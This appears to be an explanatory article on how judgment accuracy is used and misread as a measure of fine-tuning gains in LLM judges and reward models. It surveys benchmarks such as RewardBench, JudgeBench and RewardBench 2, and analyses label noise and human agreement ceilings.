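# Judgment Accuracy as a Measure of Fine-Tuning Gains in LLM Judges and Reward Models

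## What does it mean to score a model as a judge?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user supplies. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training on a smaller set of examples, which developers choose for a purpose such as following instructions. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model. Developers can also fine-tune a model to judge how good an answer is, usually one that another model wrote. Papers commonly report the success of this fine-tuning as judgment accuracy, the share of test items on which the model's verdict matches the one the test counts as right, called the reference label.

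LLM judges and reward models both evaluate answers, and the two categories overlap. An LLM judge is a language model prompted in ordinary language to score an answer or pick the best of several. A reward model rates answers to help train another model or select among its outputs. A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer. A generative reward model writes out its verdict, and in that respect it is an LLM judge used for training or selection.

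### What judges and reward models are for

The most familiar use of a judge is evaluation. A developer comparing two chatbots gives both the same questions and has a judge read the answers, which is faster and cheaper than paying people to read them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical study of LLM judges, adds two functions from an earlier survey, improving models and constructing data.

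Best-of-N selection improves a model's output without changing the model. The model generates N answers to a prompt, the judge or reward model rates each one, and the user receives the highest-rated answer. If four answers get ratings of 0.2, 1.4, −0.3 and 0.9, the user receives the second.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model's ratings to train another language model, the policy. People first compare answers to the same prompts, and a developer fits the reward model to their choices. The policy then writes answers to new prompts, and the reward model rates them. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) or GRPO (group relative policy optimization) adjusts the policy to make highly rated answers more likely. The reward model stands in for people in this second stage because they couldn't rate every answer the policy produces.

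Data filtering uses the ratings to decide what enters a dataset. *DKL* (2026), a paper on teaching new knowledge to language models, had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only those rated 10. This cut one test set from 425 pairs to 313 and another from 2,269 to 1,554. The filter removed about 71% of the pairs that human readers had found ill-formed. Rejection sampling combines filtering with selection. A model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the best ones are used for further fine-tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the Llama 2 chat models among the well-known systems that used it.

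### From scores to preferences

Most scalar reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. For a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *y_c* (the one labelled better) and a rejected answer *y_r* (the one labelled worse), with scores *r* from the reward model, the formula becomes

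$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected answer scores 1.0. *e* to the power 2.0 is 7.39, and *e* to the power 1.0 is 2.72. Dividing 7.39 by the sum of the two gives 0.731, so the model gives the chosen answer a 73% chance of being preferred. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because adding a constant to every score leaves the probability unchanged, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A single score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

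Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible under this formula. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries to lower, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the gap is 1 in the right direction and 1.31 when it is 1 in the wrong direction, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses and change the model's parameters the most. In practice, developers build a reward model by attaching a small layer to a finished language model, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) began as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general chat model, and its developers trained it on pairs that people had compared. They made one pass through the data and found that longer training gave no improvement.

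*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the formula does not allow for two equally good answers, and that it assumes people who prefer A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C, which is not always true. The formula also reduces all of an answer's qualities to one number, so a safe but unhelpful answer and a helpful but risky one must be placed on the same scale.

A generative judge instead gives its verdict as text. Lambert reproduces a widely used instruction from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, under which the model must act as an impartial judge of two answers, weigh qualities such as accuracy and depth, and ignore the answers' length and order. The model writes a short explanation and ends with the letter of the better answer, A or B, or with C for a tie, and a program then extracts the letter. Any capable chat model can do this without special training, though fine-tuning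 can help. *GRAM* (2025) describes training a generative reward model on prompts that each come with two answers, to raise the probability it assigns to the correct label, such as "A".

The two designs can overlap. The generative reward model in *RLBFF* (2025) produces a number, derived from the probabilities it assigns to the words "Yes" and "No", and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines a scalar and a generative reward model in one system. The difference hardly matters for measuring accuracy, because a pair of scores and a written letter both indicate a choice.

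### Counting correct verdicts

In the simplest format, pairwise comparison, each test item holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark that uses this format. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen answer gets the higher score. Accuracy is the percentage of wins, so a model that guesses at random gets 50%.

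In the one-of-four format, the model is correct only if it ranks the chosen answer above all three rejected ones. Random guessing yields 25%, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) argue in *RewardBench 2* leaves more room between a weak model's score and chance. A generative judge can either name the best of the four answers or rate each from 1 to 10. Ratings often tie, so Malik and colleagues give half a point if the right answer shares the top rating with one other answer and a third of a point if it shares it with two.

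In the single-answer format, the judge sees one answer and calls it acceptable or not, and the verdict counts as right if it matches the label. Some reward models learn this task directly from answers labelled correct or incorrect. This format has no comparable fixed baseline. A coin toss would still score 50%, but if 70 of 100 answers are acceptable, a judge that approves every answer scores 70%. Accuracy should therefore be reported with the share of answers labelled acceptable. *DKL* compares its judge's yes-or-no decisions with the majority view of human annotators, and also reports precision (the share of answers approved by the judge that the majority approved too) and recall (the share of answers approved by the majority that the judge approved too).

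A small pairwise test, with invented scores from a scalar reward model, can be worked by hand:

| Item | Chosen answer's score | Rejected answer's score | Gap | Probability for the chosen answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% | Yes |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 52% | Yes |
| 3 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 12% | No |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 95% | Yes |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 45% | No |

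Three of the five verdicts match the labels, so accuracy is 60%. The correct verdict on item 2 was nearly a toss-up, but it counts as much as the confident one on item 4. Errors are also weighted equally, even though the one on item 3 is serious and the one on item 5 is slight.

Accuracy changes only when a gap crosses zero, so it can give a different picture of a gain than the average loss does. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the gap on item 5, from −0.2 to 0.1. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, while the average loss over the five items falls only from 0.79 to 0.76. If fine-tuning instead changes only the gap on item 3, from −2.0 to −0.1, the average loss falls to 0.51 but accuracy stays at 60%. Accuracy therefore suits a user who needs only the order of two answers, but it can mislead one who will use the scores themselves in training.

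### One number, three claims

Papers use a rise in judgment accuracy to support claims that differ a good deal in reach.

The narrowest claim is that a model trained to judge has become a better judge. The test resembles the job, since both require verdicts on pairs of answers. The claim still depends on whether the labels are reliable and whether the answers in the test resemble those the model will judge later.

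A claim that a reward model has improved is about more than its benchmark accuracy. People use reward models to get better answers from best-of-N selection or better policies from RLHF, and the benchmark measures neither. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy tracked the results of best-of-N selection closely, but tracked the results of PPO training much less closely.

The broadest claim is that a general model has improved as a whole. A developer might conclude this after fine-tuning a chat model and finding that it picks the better answer more often, perhaps assuming that a model that can recognise a good answer is closer to writing one. This link between judging and writing is a hypothesis that counting correct verdicts cannot establish.

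The three claims are easy to confuse because one table often lists all the models. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led with 84.1%. LMUnit, Contextual AI's model for evaluating text, scored 82.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading general model at the time, scored 79.5%. Nobody would infer that the small Skywork model was a better assistant than Gemini, but the same inference can seem natural when comparing a chat model before and after fine-tuning.

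Some chat models can be scored for judgment accuracy without writing a verdict. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. To score DPO models, Lambert and colleagues measured how much more probable each answer had become under the trained model than under the model it started from, and counted a win when the chosen answer had gained more. The 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2, an open chat model, scored 76.1% overall by this method in 2024, but only 52.8% on a group of older preference test sets, where several purpose-built reward models scored around 75%.

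### Why accuracy is the usual measure

Accuracy is popular mainly because it is easy to measure. The answers and labels already exist, so a researcher only has to run the model over them and count its correct judgments. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most with four answers each, and a scalar reward model needs one short pass over each answer. Lambert suggests that people who train small reward models keep a test of just 50 to 200 examples, which they can run repeatedly while adjusting the training settings.

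Finding out what a reward model does in RLHF takes far more work than measuring its accuracy. The researcher has to train a policy against it, often with several settings, and then test that policy. Malik and colleagues scored each policy by its average over nine tasks, and they needed a new training run for every reward model they compared. They say a good benchmark should predict the results of such experiments so that researchers don't have to run them. Accuracy also puts scalar models, judges that write verdicts and DPO models on a common scale from 0 to 100, whatever the range of their raw scores.

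Gains from fine-tuning a judge are usually reported in a form like this invented example: "fine-tuning raised accuracy from 80.0% to 82.9% on 350 pairs". The base model gave 280 correct verdicts and the fine-tuned model gave 290. The gain of ten is a net figure, so the fine-tuned model may have corrected ten errors and made no new ones, or corrected forty and made thirty new ones. From that sentence alone, a reader cannot know who labelled the pairs, what data the model was trained on, or whether anyone got a better answer as a result.

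## How are the benchmarks built?

A benchmark builder first collects prompts from older tests or logs of real chatbot conversations, or writes new ones. Language models then answer each prompt until the builder has at least one good answer and one bad one. To label which is which, the builder can have people vote, run a program that checks the answers, or use another language model. The builder then removes items that have doubtful labels, are too easy or overlap with other tests, and sorts the rest into domains such as mathematics or safety.

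These choices determine what a judge has to do to score well. Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", with 408 as the chosen answer. The builder could get a rejected answer from a weak model, tell a strong model to include an error in its working, or sample a strong model repeatedly until it makes a mistake without being told to. The label is the same each time, but the judge may be able to spot the weak model's answer by its clumsy prose, while it may have to check the multiplication to catch the strong model's mistake.

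### RewardBench and RM-Bench

Before RewardBench, developers tested reward models mainly on held-out parts of the preference data from earlier RLHF projects. Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on this data at 60 to 70%, because the people who labelled it often disagreed. Several newer training sets had no test set. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs in which one answer was worse for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug or an incorrect fact. For RewardBench, they assembled 2,985 pairs in four sections, mostly from existing tests.

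The Chat section has 358 pairs that test basic chat ability. In 100 of them, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer and Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model, wrote the rejected one. Other pairs come from MT-Bench, and the easiest of those pair an answer rated 10 with one rated 1. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, including MT-Bench pairs with closer ratings (7 or 8 against 5 or 6) and 419 pairs from LLMBar, a test set most of which was designed to fool LLM judges. Some of LLMBar's rejected answers read well but respond to a slightly different prompt.

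In most of the 740 Safety pairs, the chosen answer is a refusal. But in 250 pairs, the prompt is harmless and only contains a word that makes it sound dangerous, so the chosen answer is a helpful reply. A reward model that always prefers the refusal gets those 250 pairs wrong.

The Reasoning section (1,431 pairs) has 984 coding pairs and 447 mathematics pairs. The coding pairs compare correct code with buggy code, across six programming languages. The mathematics pairs compare a reference solution written by a person with a faulty one written by a model, so a judge could choose correctly just by recognising which solution the person wrote. The older preference test sets form a fifth section, which has half weight in the overall score.

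RM-Bench, also from 2024, reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the length and style of the answers. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, the benchmark is meant to test sensitivity to subtle differences in content and resistance to stylistic bias, and to match the performance of trained policies more closely. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) lists 129 chat samples, 441 on safety, 529 on mathematics and 228 on programming, each at three levels of difficulty. Every prompt has three versions of the chosen answer and three of the rejected one, which makes nine comparisons. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the average over all nine.

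The grid removes the advantage of judging by style. Suppose the versions run from plain to elaborate, and a judge always prefers the more elaborate answer. It is right in the three comparisons where the chosen answer is more elaborate, wrong in the three where the rejected answer is more elaborate, and has to guess in the three where both are equally elaborate. It therefore averages 50%, but would score 100% on a benchmark with only the first three comparisons.

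### JudgeBench, Preference Proxy Evaluations and RMB

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test judges on questions too difficult for crowdworkers to label reliably, so they used questions that already had a known answer or a program to check answers. The general knowledge questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, and the coding questions came from LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from programming contests. The reasoning and mathematics questions came from LiveBench, which adds new questions every month.

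Tan and colleagues turned the questions into pairs of answers by having GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, answer each question several times. They graded every answer, dropped the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each remaining question. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Taking both answers from the same model also kept their style similar.

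The automatic graders sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because of its format, so a judge could have picked the answer marked correct by comparing formatting alone. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers too, and removed any that the two methods graded differently. The benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

However, the pairs are hardest for the model that wrote them. Tan and colleagues repeated the process with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the writer and got 270 pairs. Claude's accuracy as a judge was 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on Claude's pairs, slightly below the 56.6% it scored on its own, so Claude's pairs were probably harder in general. A ranking of judges therefore depends partly on which model wrote the answers.

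Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), presented in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, to predict how well a reward model works in training. One part of the benchmark uses human votes, and the other uses checkable answers. They objected to labels from LLM judges, which can carry the judges' biases, and to rejected answers that someone had damaged on purpose, because the errors in actual use are different.

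The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these comparisons and filtered out duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations. They then drew 16,038 votes from the remainder, cast by 6,120 people on answers from 20 models, in more than 121 languages. They can collect new votes at any time if the old ones leak into training data.

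For the other part, four models each answered up to 500 prompts from each of five existing tests, writing 32 answers per prompt. The tests cover general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Frick and colleagues dropped prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong. They also dropped most of those with under 10% or over 90% right, partly because a rare correct answer may be a lucky guess with nonsensical reasoning. That left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers. To measure accuracy, they drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer. The full sets of 32 can also be used to test how well a reward model selects from a larger group.

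RMB, another benchmark from 2024, has 25,845 instances across 49 practical scenarios, according to *Reason Only When Needed*. Malik and colleagues report that its prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and that an LLM judge decided which answers were better. Accuracy on RMB therefore measures agreement with another model.

### RewardBench 2

Most earlier benchmarks took their prompts from tests that developers also use to evaluate finished chat models. If a reward model was trained on those prompts, its benchmark score and the later test results can rise together for that reason alone. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 largely from new prompts. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots and agreed to share through WildChat.

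Classifiers sorted the prompts by quality and topic, and further checks, many of them done by hand, reduced an initial set of about 3,000. The prompts were also compared with 20 widely used evaluations to make sure none overlapped. Twenty models supplied most of the answers. This variety mattered because reward models slightly preferred the writing of the model they were built from.

Five of the six domains use the one-of-four format. The last column of the table gives the scores of the 2025 leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

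| Domain | Prompts | Where the wrong answers come from | What decides the label | Skywork's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Models' own mistakes and deliberately planted errors | Agreement between two LLM judges | 84.6% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Answers that break a stated constraint | A checking program | 66.3% |
| Math | 183 | Models' own mistakes | A majority vote of model answers, then a manual check | 77.6% |
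| Safety | 450 | Answers that comply with a request they should decline | GPT-4o with written criteria, then a manual check | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to a rewritten prompt | The way the answers were produced | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Incorrect answers to questions with many correct ones | A manual check | 81.2% |

In Factuality, GPT-4o first sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each group of four, and Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. They checked only a sample of the rest themselves, so errors that both models made can remain in the labels.

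For precise instruction following, they added a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" to each prompt. A program can verify such a constraint, but an answer that meets it may still be poor. To keep the answers roughly equal in quality, they took all four answers to a prompt from the same model. They also removed the strictest word-level constraints, which tended to spoil the writing.

The Math labels took more work. Each model answered a prompt five times, and the most common answer became the reference. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then checked which answers matched the reference. Rounding, units and long answers caused grading errors, so Malik and colleagues checked every item by hand. One prompt gives a triangle's angles as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The chosen answer says it is acute and scalene. All three rejected answers call it obtuse,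 and some treat 80° as greater than 90°. A judge that knows what an obtuse angle is knows enough to reject all three.

The Safety domain had the opposite problem, too few bad answers. Malik and colleagues adapted its prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset about when models should decline a request, and left out some categories on which people disagree. Most recent models declined correctly, so the researchers used models with weak safeguards and gave others special instructions to make them comply.

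For Focus, a language model rewrote each prompt slightly, and the answers to the rewritten prompts became the rejected answers to the original. In one item, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The chosen answer sets out arguments on both sides. The rejected answers discuss the bombings' effects on international relations, their environmental impact and the change in American public opinion. Each could be accurate and well written, but none answers the question. Malik and colleagues checked that this method worked in general but did not check every item.

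The Ties domain has its own scoring method because its questions have several right answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven. A reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. The domain score is a weighted combination of these two criteria.

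Suppose a reward model scores red 3.1, green 2.9, violet 2.6 and brown 1.0. The lowest right answer beats the wrong one by 1.6, and the right answers differ by at most 0.5, so the model meets both requirements. Another model scores red 5.0, green 3.0, violet 2.0 and brown 1.5. It also ranks all the right answers above the wrong one, but the lowest leads by only 0.5, while the right answers differ by up to 3.0. A policy trained on these scores would have a stronger incentive to say "red" every time than to avoid saying "brown".

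Some Ties prompts have 20 or more answers, so generative judges must rate each answer separately in this domain, according to the benchmark's instructions as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The overall RewardBench 2 score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Because Ties has fewer prompts than Focus, one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt.

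### How the wrong answers shape the test

Skywork's scores ranged from 98.4% on Focus to 66.3% on precise instruction following. A judge can solve most Focus items by comparing the topic of each answer with the question. In precise instruction following, all four answers are on topic and come from the same model, and the deciding feature may be a single letter. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower than Skywork on Focus, at 80.5%, but higher on Math, at 89.8% to Skywork's 77.6%. Their overall averages were less than five points apart. A fine-tuned judge whose average rises five points could therefore have become better at mathematics, or merely better at noticing off-topic answers.

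Models seem to detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. Malik and colleagues built versions of the Factuality domain whose rejected answers contained only natural mistakes, only planted errors, or both. Reward models had the most trouble with the natural mistakes. The researchers kept both types because natural mistakes alone would have left too few items. Planted errors can be conspicuous. For example, one rejected answer about cricket describes a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, which nobody who knows the game would believe. If fine-tuning raises accuracy only on errors like this, the judge may have learned what planted errors look like.

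Natural mistakes can also come with cues, such as length. Frick and colleagues included a baseline in PPE called NaiveVerbosityModel, which evidently judges by length. It scored about 50% on four of the five checkable tests but only 31% on coding. If it was choosing the longer answer, choosing the shorter one would have scored about 69%. Only one of the 15 judges and reward models in the same table scored higher on coding.

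The differences in construction also make raw percentages hard to compare across benchmarks. One reward model that Malik and colleagues trained scored 85.9% on RewardBench, 68.4% on RM-Bench, 68.0% on RewardBench 2 and 60.8% on PPE's checkable pairs. However, the benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Across 17 of the researchers' own reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 had a linear correlation of 0.97 with scores on RewardBench and 0.96 with scores on RM-Bench. These figures probably overstate the agreement, because the 17 included some very poor models that the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed labels, and any reasonable benchmark would rank those last. Among models from other developers, scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less well.

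### How fast scores have risen

In June 2024 the best open model on RewardBench, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0% with the older test sets included and averaged 90.8% on the four main sections alone. By October 2024 the top score on those four sections was 94.1%. In March 2026 *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* described the benchmark as close to saturation, the point at which scores are too near the maximum to separate good models. Yue and colleagues found in 2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model not specially trained as a judge, scored 89.7% with a plain prompt.

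Small models can now score close to the maximum on parts of RewardBench after a little training. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a judge with 7 billion parameters on mathematics alone, and its accuracy on the benchmark's mathematics pairs rose from 86.6% to 96.4%. Training the same base model only on safety pairs also raised its mathematics score, to 92.6%, so some of the gain may come from general practice at giving verdicts. A model that scores 96.4% can also gain at most 3.6 more points, however much its mathematical judgment improves.

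RM-Bench, which was designed to be harder than RewardBench, may also be nearing saturation. Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a page that collects published results, lists an RM-Bench score of 96 for a version of Skywork-Reward-V2. This secondary source is weaker evidence than a result from the model's developers, but it suggests that RM-Bench stayed difficult for only a year or two.

JudgeBench looked much harder when it appeared. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with one that made it write its own answer before judging. Both scores are weak, but they are better than chance. Tan and colleagues showed each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and counted inconsistent verdicts as errors, so a judge that tossed a coin each time would be right on both showings for only 25% of the pairs. They called the 50.9% no better than guessing, but that comparison assumes one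 guess per pair.

Models that reason at length before answering soon did much better. In a later version of the paper, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.4%, and its o3-mini scored 70.6% at the lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at the highest. At the highest setting, o3-mini got all 42 coding pairs right but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so 80.9% is best treated as a minimum for what current systems can do. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, published in 2026, still relied on older figures, describing JudgeBench as highly challenging because GPT-4o and the top reward models reached only about 64%.

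RewardBench 2 restored the room for improvement that RewardBench had lost. In 2025, models that led on the first version scored 20 points or more lower on the second. In June 2026, Yue and colleagues reported 86.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on five domains of RewardBench 2, leaving out Ties. Skywork's 2025 average on the same five domains was 84.7%, so the like-for-like rise is about two points. This comparison is approximate because Yue and colleagues set aside 100 items per domain to develop their method and tested on the others.

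Yue and colleagues did not fine-tune the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 68.3% with a plain prompt. They then used the 100 items to write reusable judging instructions for each domain, which told the model what to check and in what order, and these added 18.5 points. Accuracy on Safety rose from 68.0% to 96.4%. The model can hardly have learned much about danger from a page of instructions, so its earlier judgments probably followed a different refusal policy from the one used for the labels. Accuracy on precise instruction following rose from 45.0% to 76.1%, though only 60 prompts remained for that test.

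### What is left to measure

On RewardBench 2, precise instruction following still has the most room for improvement, followed by Factuality and Math, where the 2026 result was about 84 to 85%. Focus and Safety have little room left, with scores already above 90%. On JudgeBench, the knowledge questions had the most room for improvement in the latest table.

Developers have also begun to build benchmarks for material that the general ones hardly cover. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests judgments of long pieces of writing, asking generative judges both to score each answer and to select the best one. Many powerful generative models had middling results on most of its subsets, and most of the leaders were models trained to output a score. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests preferences between legal answers. General benchmarks give little information about judgment in such areas, so a high average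 on RewardBench 2 would not show whether a judge can assess a contract.

Some newer tests replace the single label with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions. Yue and colleagues say that human-written rubrics can improve evaluation in specialised fields, but that rubrics a model writes afresh for each prompt often made judging worse. The small general model Qwen3-8B dropped from 57.0% to 50.6% on RewardBench 2 when it used rubrics it had written itself.

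To find out why, Yue and colleagues took 200 failures from each domain and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash sort them by cause. Missing criteria accounted for 34.2% and rigid or misdirected ones for 24.1%. Qwen3-8B had written each rubric from the prompt, before seeing any answers, so it often failed to anticipate which differences between answers would matter. People who write rubrics face the same difficulty, though a physician has a better idea of which mistakes to expect.

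## What does agreement show when the labels are opinions or another model's output?

The meaning of a gain in judgment accuracy depends on where the reference labels came from. Some labels can be checked, some record which answer people preferred, and others are verdicts from a strong language model.

Suppose fine-tuning raises a judge's score from 80% to 85%. If the labels are checkable, the judge now gives more correct verdicts on questions like those in the test, though possibly for the wrong reasons. If the labels are human votes, the judge now predicts those voters' choices more often. If the labels came from GPT-4, the judge now agrees with GPT-4 more often, perhaps even where GPT-4 is wrong.

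RewardBench 2 mixes these sources. Frick and colleagues score votes and checkable answers separately. They treat correctness as a stand-in for preference, assuming that experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. They also exclude tie votes, which probably removes many pairs that people found hard to tell apart.

### How label errors change a score

Any set of labels can contain errors. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites studies in which roughly 5% of the labels in real-world datasets were wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) noted that researchers had studied wrong labels extensively in training data but much less in test sets.

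For pairs of answers, the effect of random errors is easy to work out. Let *a* be the judge's true accuracy and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. The judge matches the label when both are right, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *e*). It also matches when both are wrong, because a pair has only one wrong choice, and this happens with probability (1 − *a*)*e*. Adding the two gives

$$\text{observed accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = (1-2e)\,a + e$$

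If 10% of the labels are wrong, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82% (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.1). Raising its true accuracy to 95% raises its score to 86%, so a real gain of five points appears as four. Random label errors shrink the measured gain but don't reverse it as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

The formula assumes that the judge is no more likely to be wrong on a mislabelled pair than on any other. This holds, for example, if labelling errors are unrelated to the content of the prompt and answers. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) uses a common version of this assumption, in which the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label.

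Under this assumption, a perfect judge scores 1 − *e*, or 90% in the example, because it disagrees with every wrong label. In every 100 labels, a judge that scores 93% must match at least 3 of the 10 wrong ones, even if it matches all 90 correct ones. Such a score suggests that the judge has learned the labels' errors, but it could also mean that the error rate is lower than the researchers thought or that the score is due to chance on a small test.

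A judge can learn label errors without passing that limit. The table gives invented results on 1,000 pairs, of which 100 have the wrong label:

| Judge | Matches on 900 correct labels | Matches on 100 wrong labels | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 810 | 10 | 82% | 90% |
| After learning to judge better | 855 | 5 | 86% | 95% |
| After learning the label errors | 810 | 50 | 86% | 86% |

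The two fine-tuned judges have the same score, but one has improved by five points and the other has become four points worse. Since the score alone doesn't show whether a judge has improved or become worse, a researcher would have to relabel some of the pairs more carefully and test the judge on those.

Preference labels are unlikely to meet the independence assumption. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement, and reward models tend to memorise erroneous patterns in their training data. If the same people or the same model labelled both the training and test data, a reward model can be marked correct for repeating an error it memorised.

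Patterned errors in training labels may also harm a model more than random ones. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) studies a small model that picks one of several options for a message. It estimates that random errors in 3.5% of the labels would lower the model's accuracy by 0.1 points, while the same number of errors between easily confused options would lower it by 1.3 points.

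### How often people agree

Agreement between people limits how well any judge can predict their votes. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023), a paper on fine-tuned judges, cites 82% as the highest agreement among people on MT-Bench. Agreement can be much lower on longer material. Three annotators with PhDs ranked the AI-written research reports for each task in the benchmark *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026). They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing their rankings.

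The ceiling on a judge's accuracy can be higher than these percentages. Suppose that on every pair, 90% of people prefer one answer and 10% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A judge that always picks the more popular answer matches a randomly chosen person 90% of the time, which is the ceiling.

But the same 82% could arise if everyone agreed on 64% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 36%. No judge could do better than chance on the evenly split pairs, so the ceiling would be 64% plus half of 36%, or 82%. These are the two extremes, so an agreement rate of 82% allows a ceiling anywhere from 82% to 90%. For an agreement rate of 63% on pairs, the range is 63% to about 75%. Both ranges assume that one randomly chosen person supplies each label.

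Taking labels from a majority vote raises the ceiling on how often a judge can agree with them. If 90% of people favour one answer on every pair, the majority of three people will favour it 97% of the time, and the majority of five 99% of the time. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on image generation, describes agreement between annotators as a "practical human reference ceiling" but takes its reference labels from the majority of five people. A judge could exceed that supposed ceiling without having learned anything improper.

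Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, scored each human rater against the average of the others and warned that the result is not an upper limit on a judge's score. On one set of long answers to questions from Reddit, human raters scored 55.4% by this method, while three LLM judges scored between 65.0% and 71.6% against the full set of raters. A baseline that knew only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written each answer scored 68.1%, so beating individual raters on this set required little or no judgment of the answers.

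The arithmetic is the same whether the minority made a mistake or has different tastes, but the interpretation changes, because nobody is wrong if 30% of people prefer the shorter of two correct answers. If the same few people labelled both the training and the test pairs, a judge can learn what they like and score above the ceiling for the general public. The judge has become better at predicting those people's choices, which may or may not make it useful to anyone else.

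### Imitating a labelling model

Zhu, Wang and Wang fine-tuned Vicuna, an early open chat model, on GPT-4's judgments of answers to 100,000 questions. They tested the resulting judges, called JudgeLM, on 5,000 more questions labelled by GPT-4 and on a separate test labelled by people. Both tests allow ties.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4's labels | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 81.1% | 65.1% |
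| JudgeLM-13B | 84.3% | 69.0% |
| JudgeLM-33B | 89.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4 | – | 66.5% |

The largest judge's agreement is 14 points lower on the human labels, but the two tests use different questions, so the source of the labels may explain only part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues also report that a version of this judge passed 90% agreement with GPT-4, and they say this surpasses agreement between people, citing MT-Bench's 82%. The higher figure doesn't mean the judge is better than a person, because it measures how closely a model imitates its teacher, while the 82% measures how often people share a preference.

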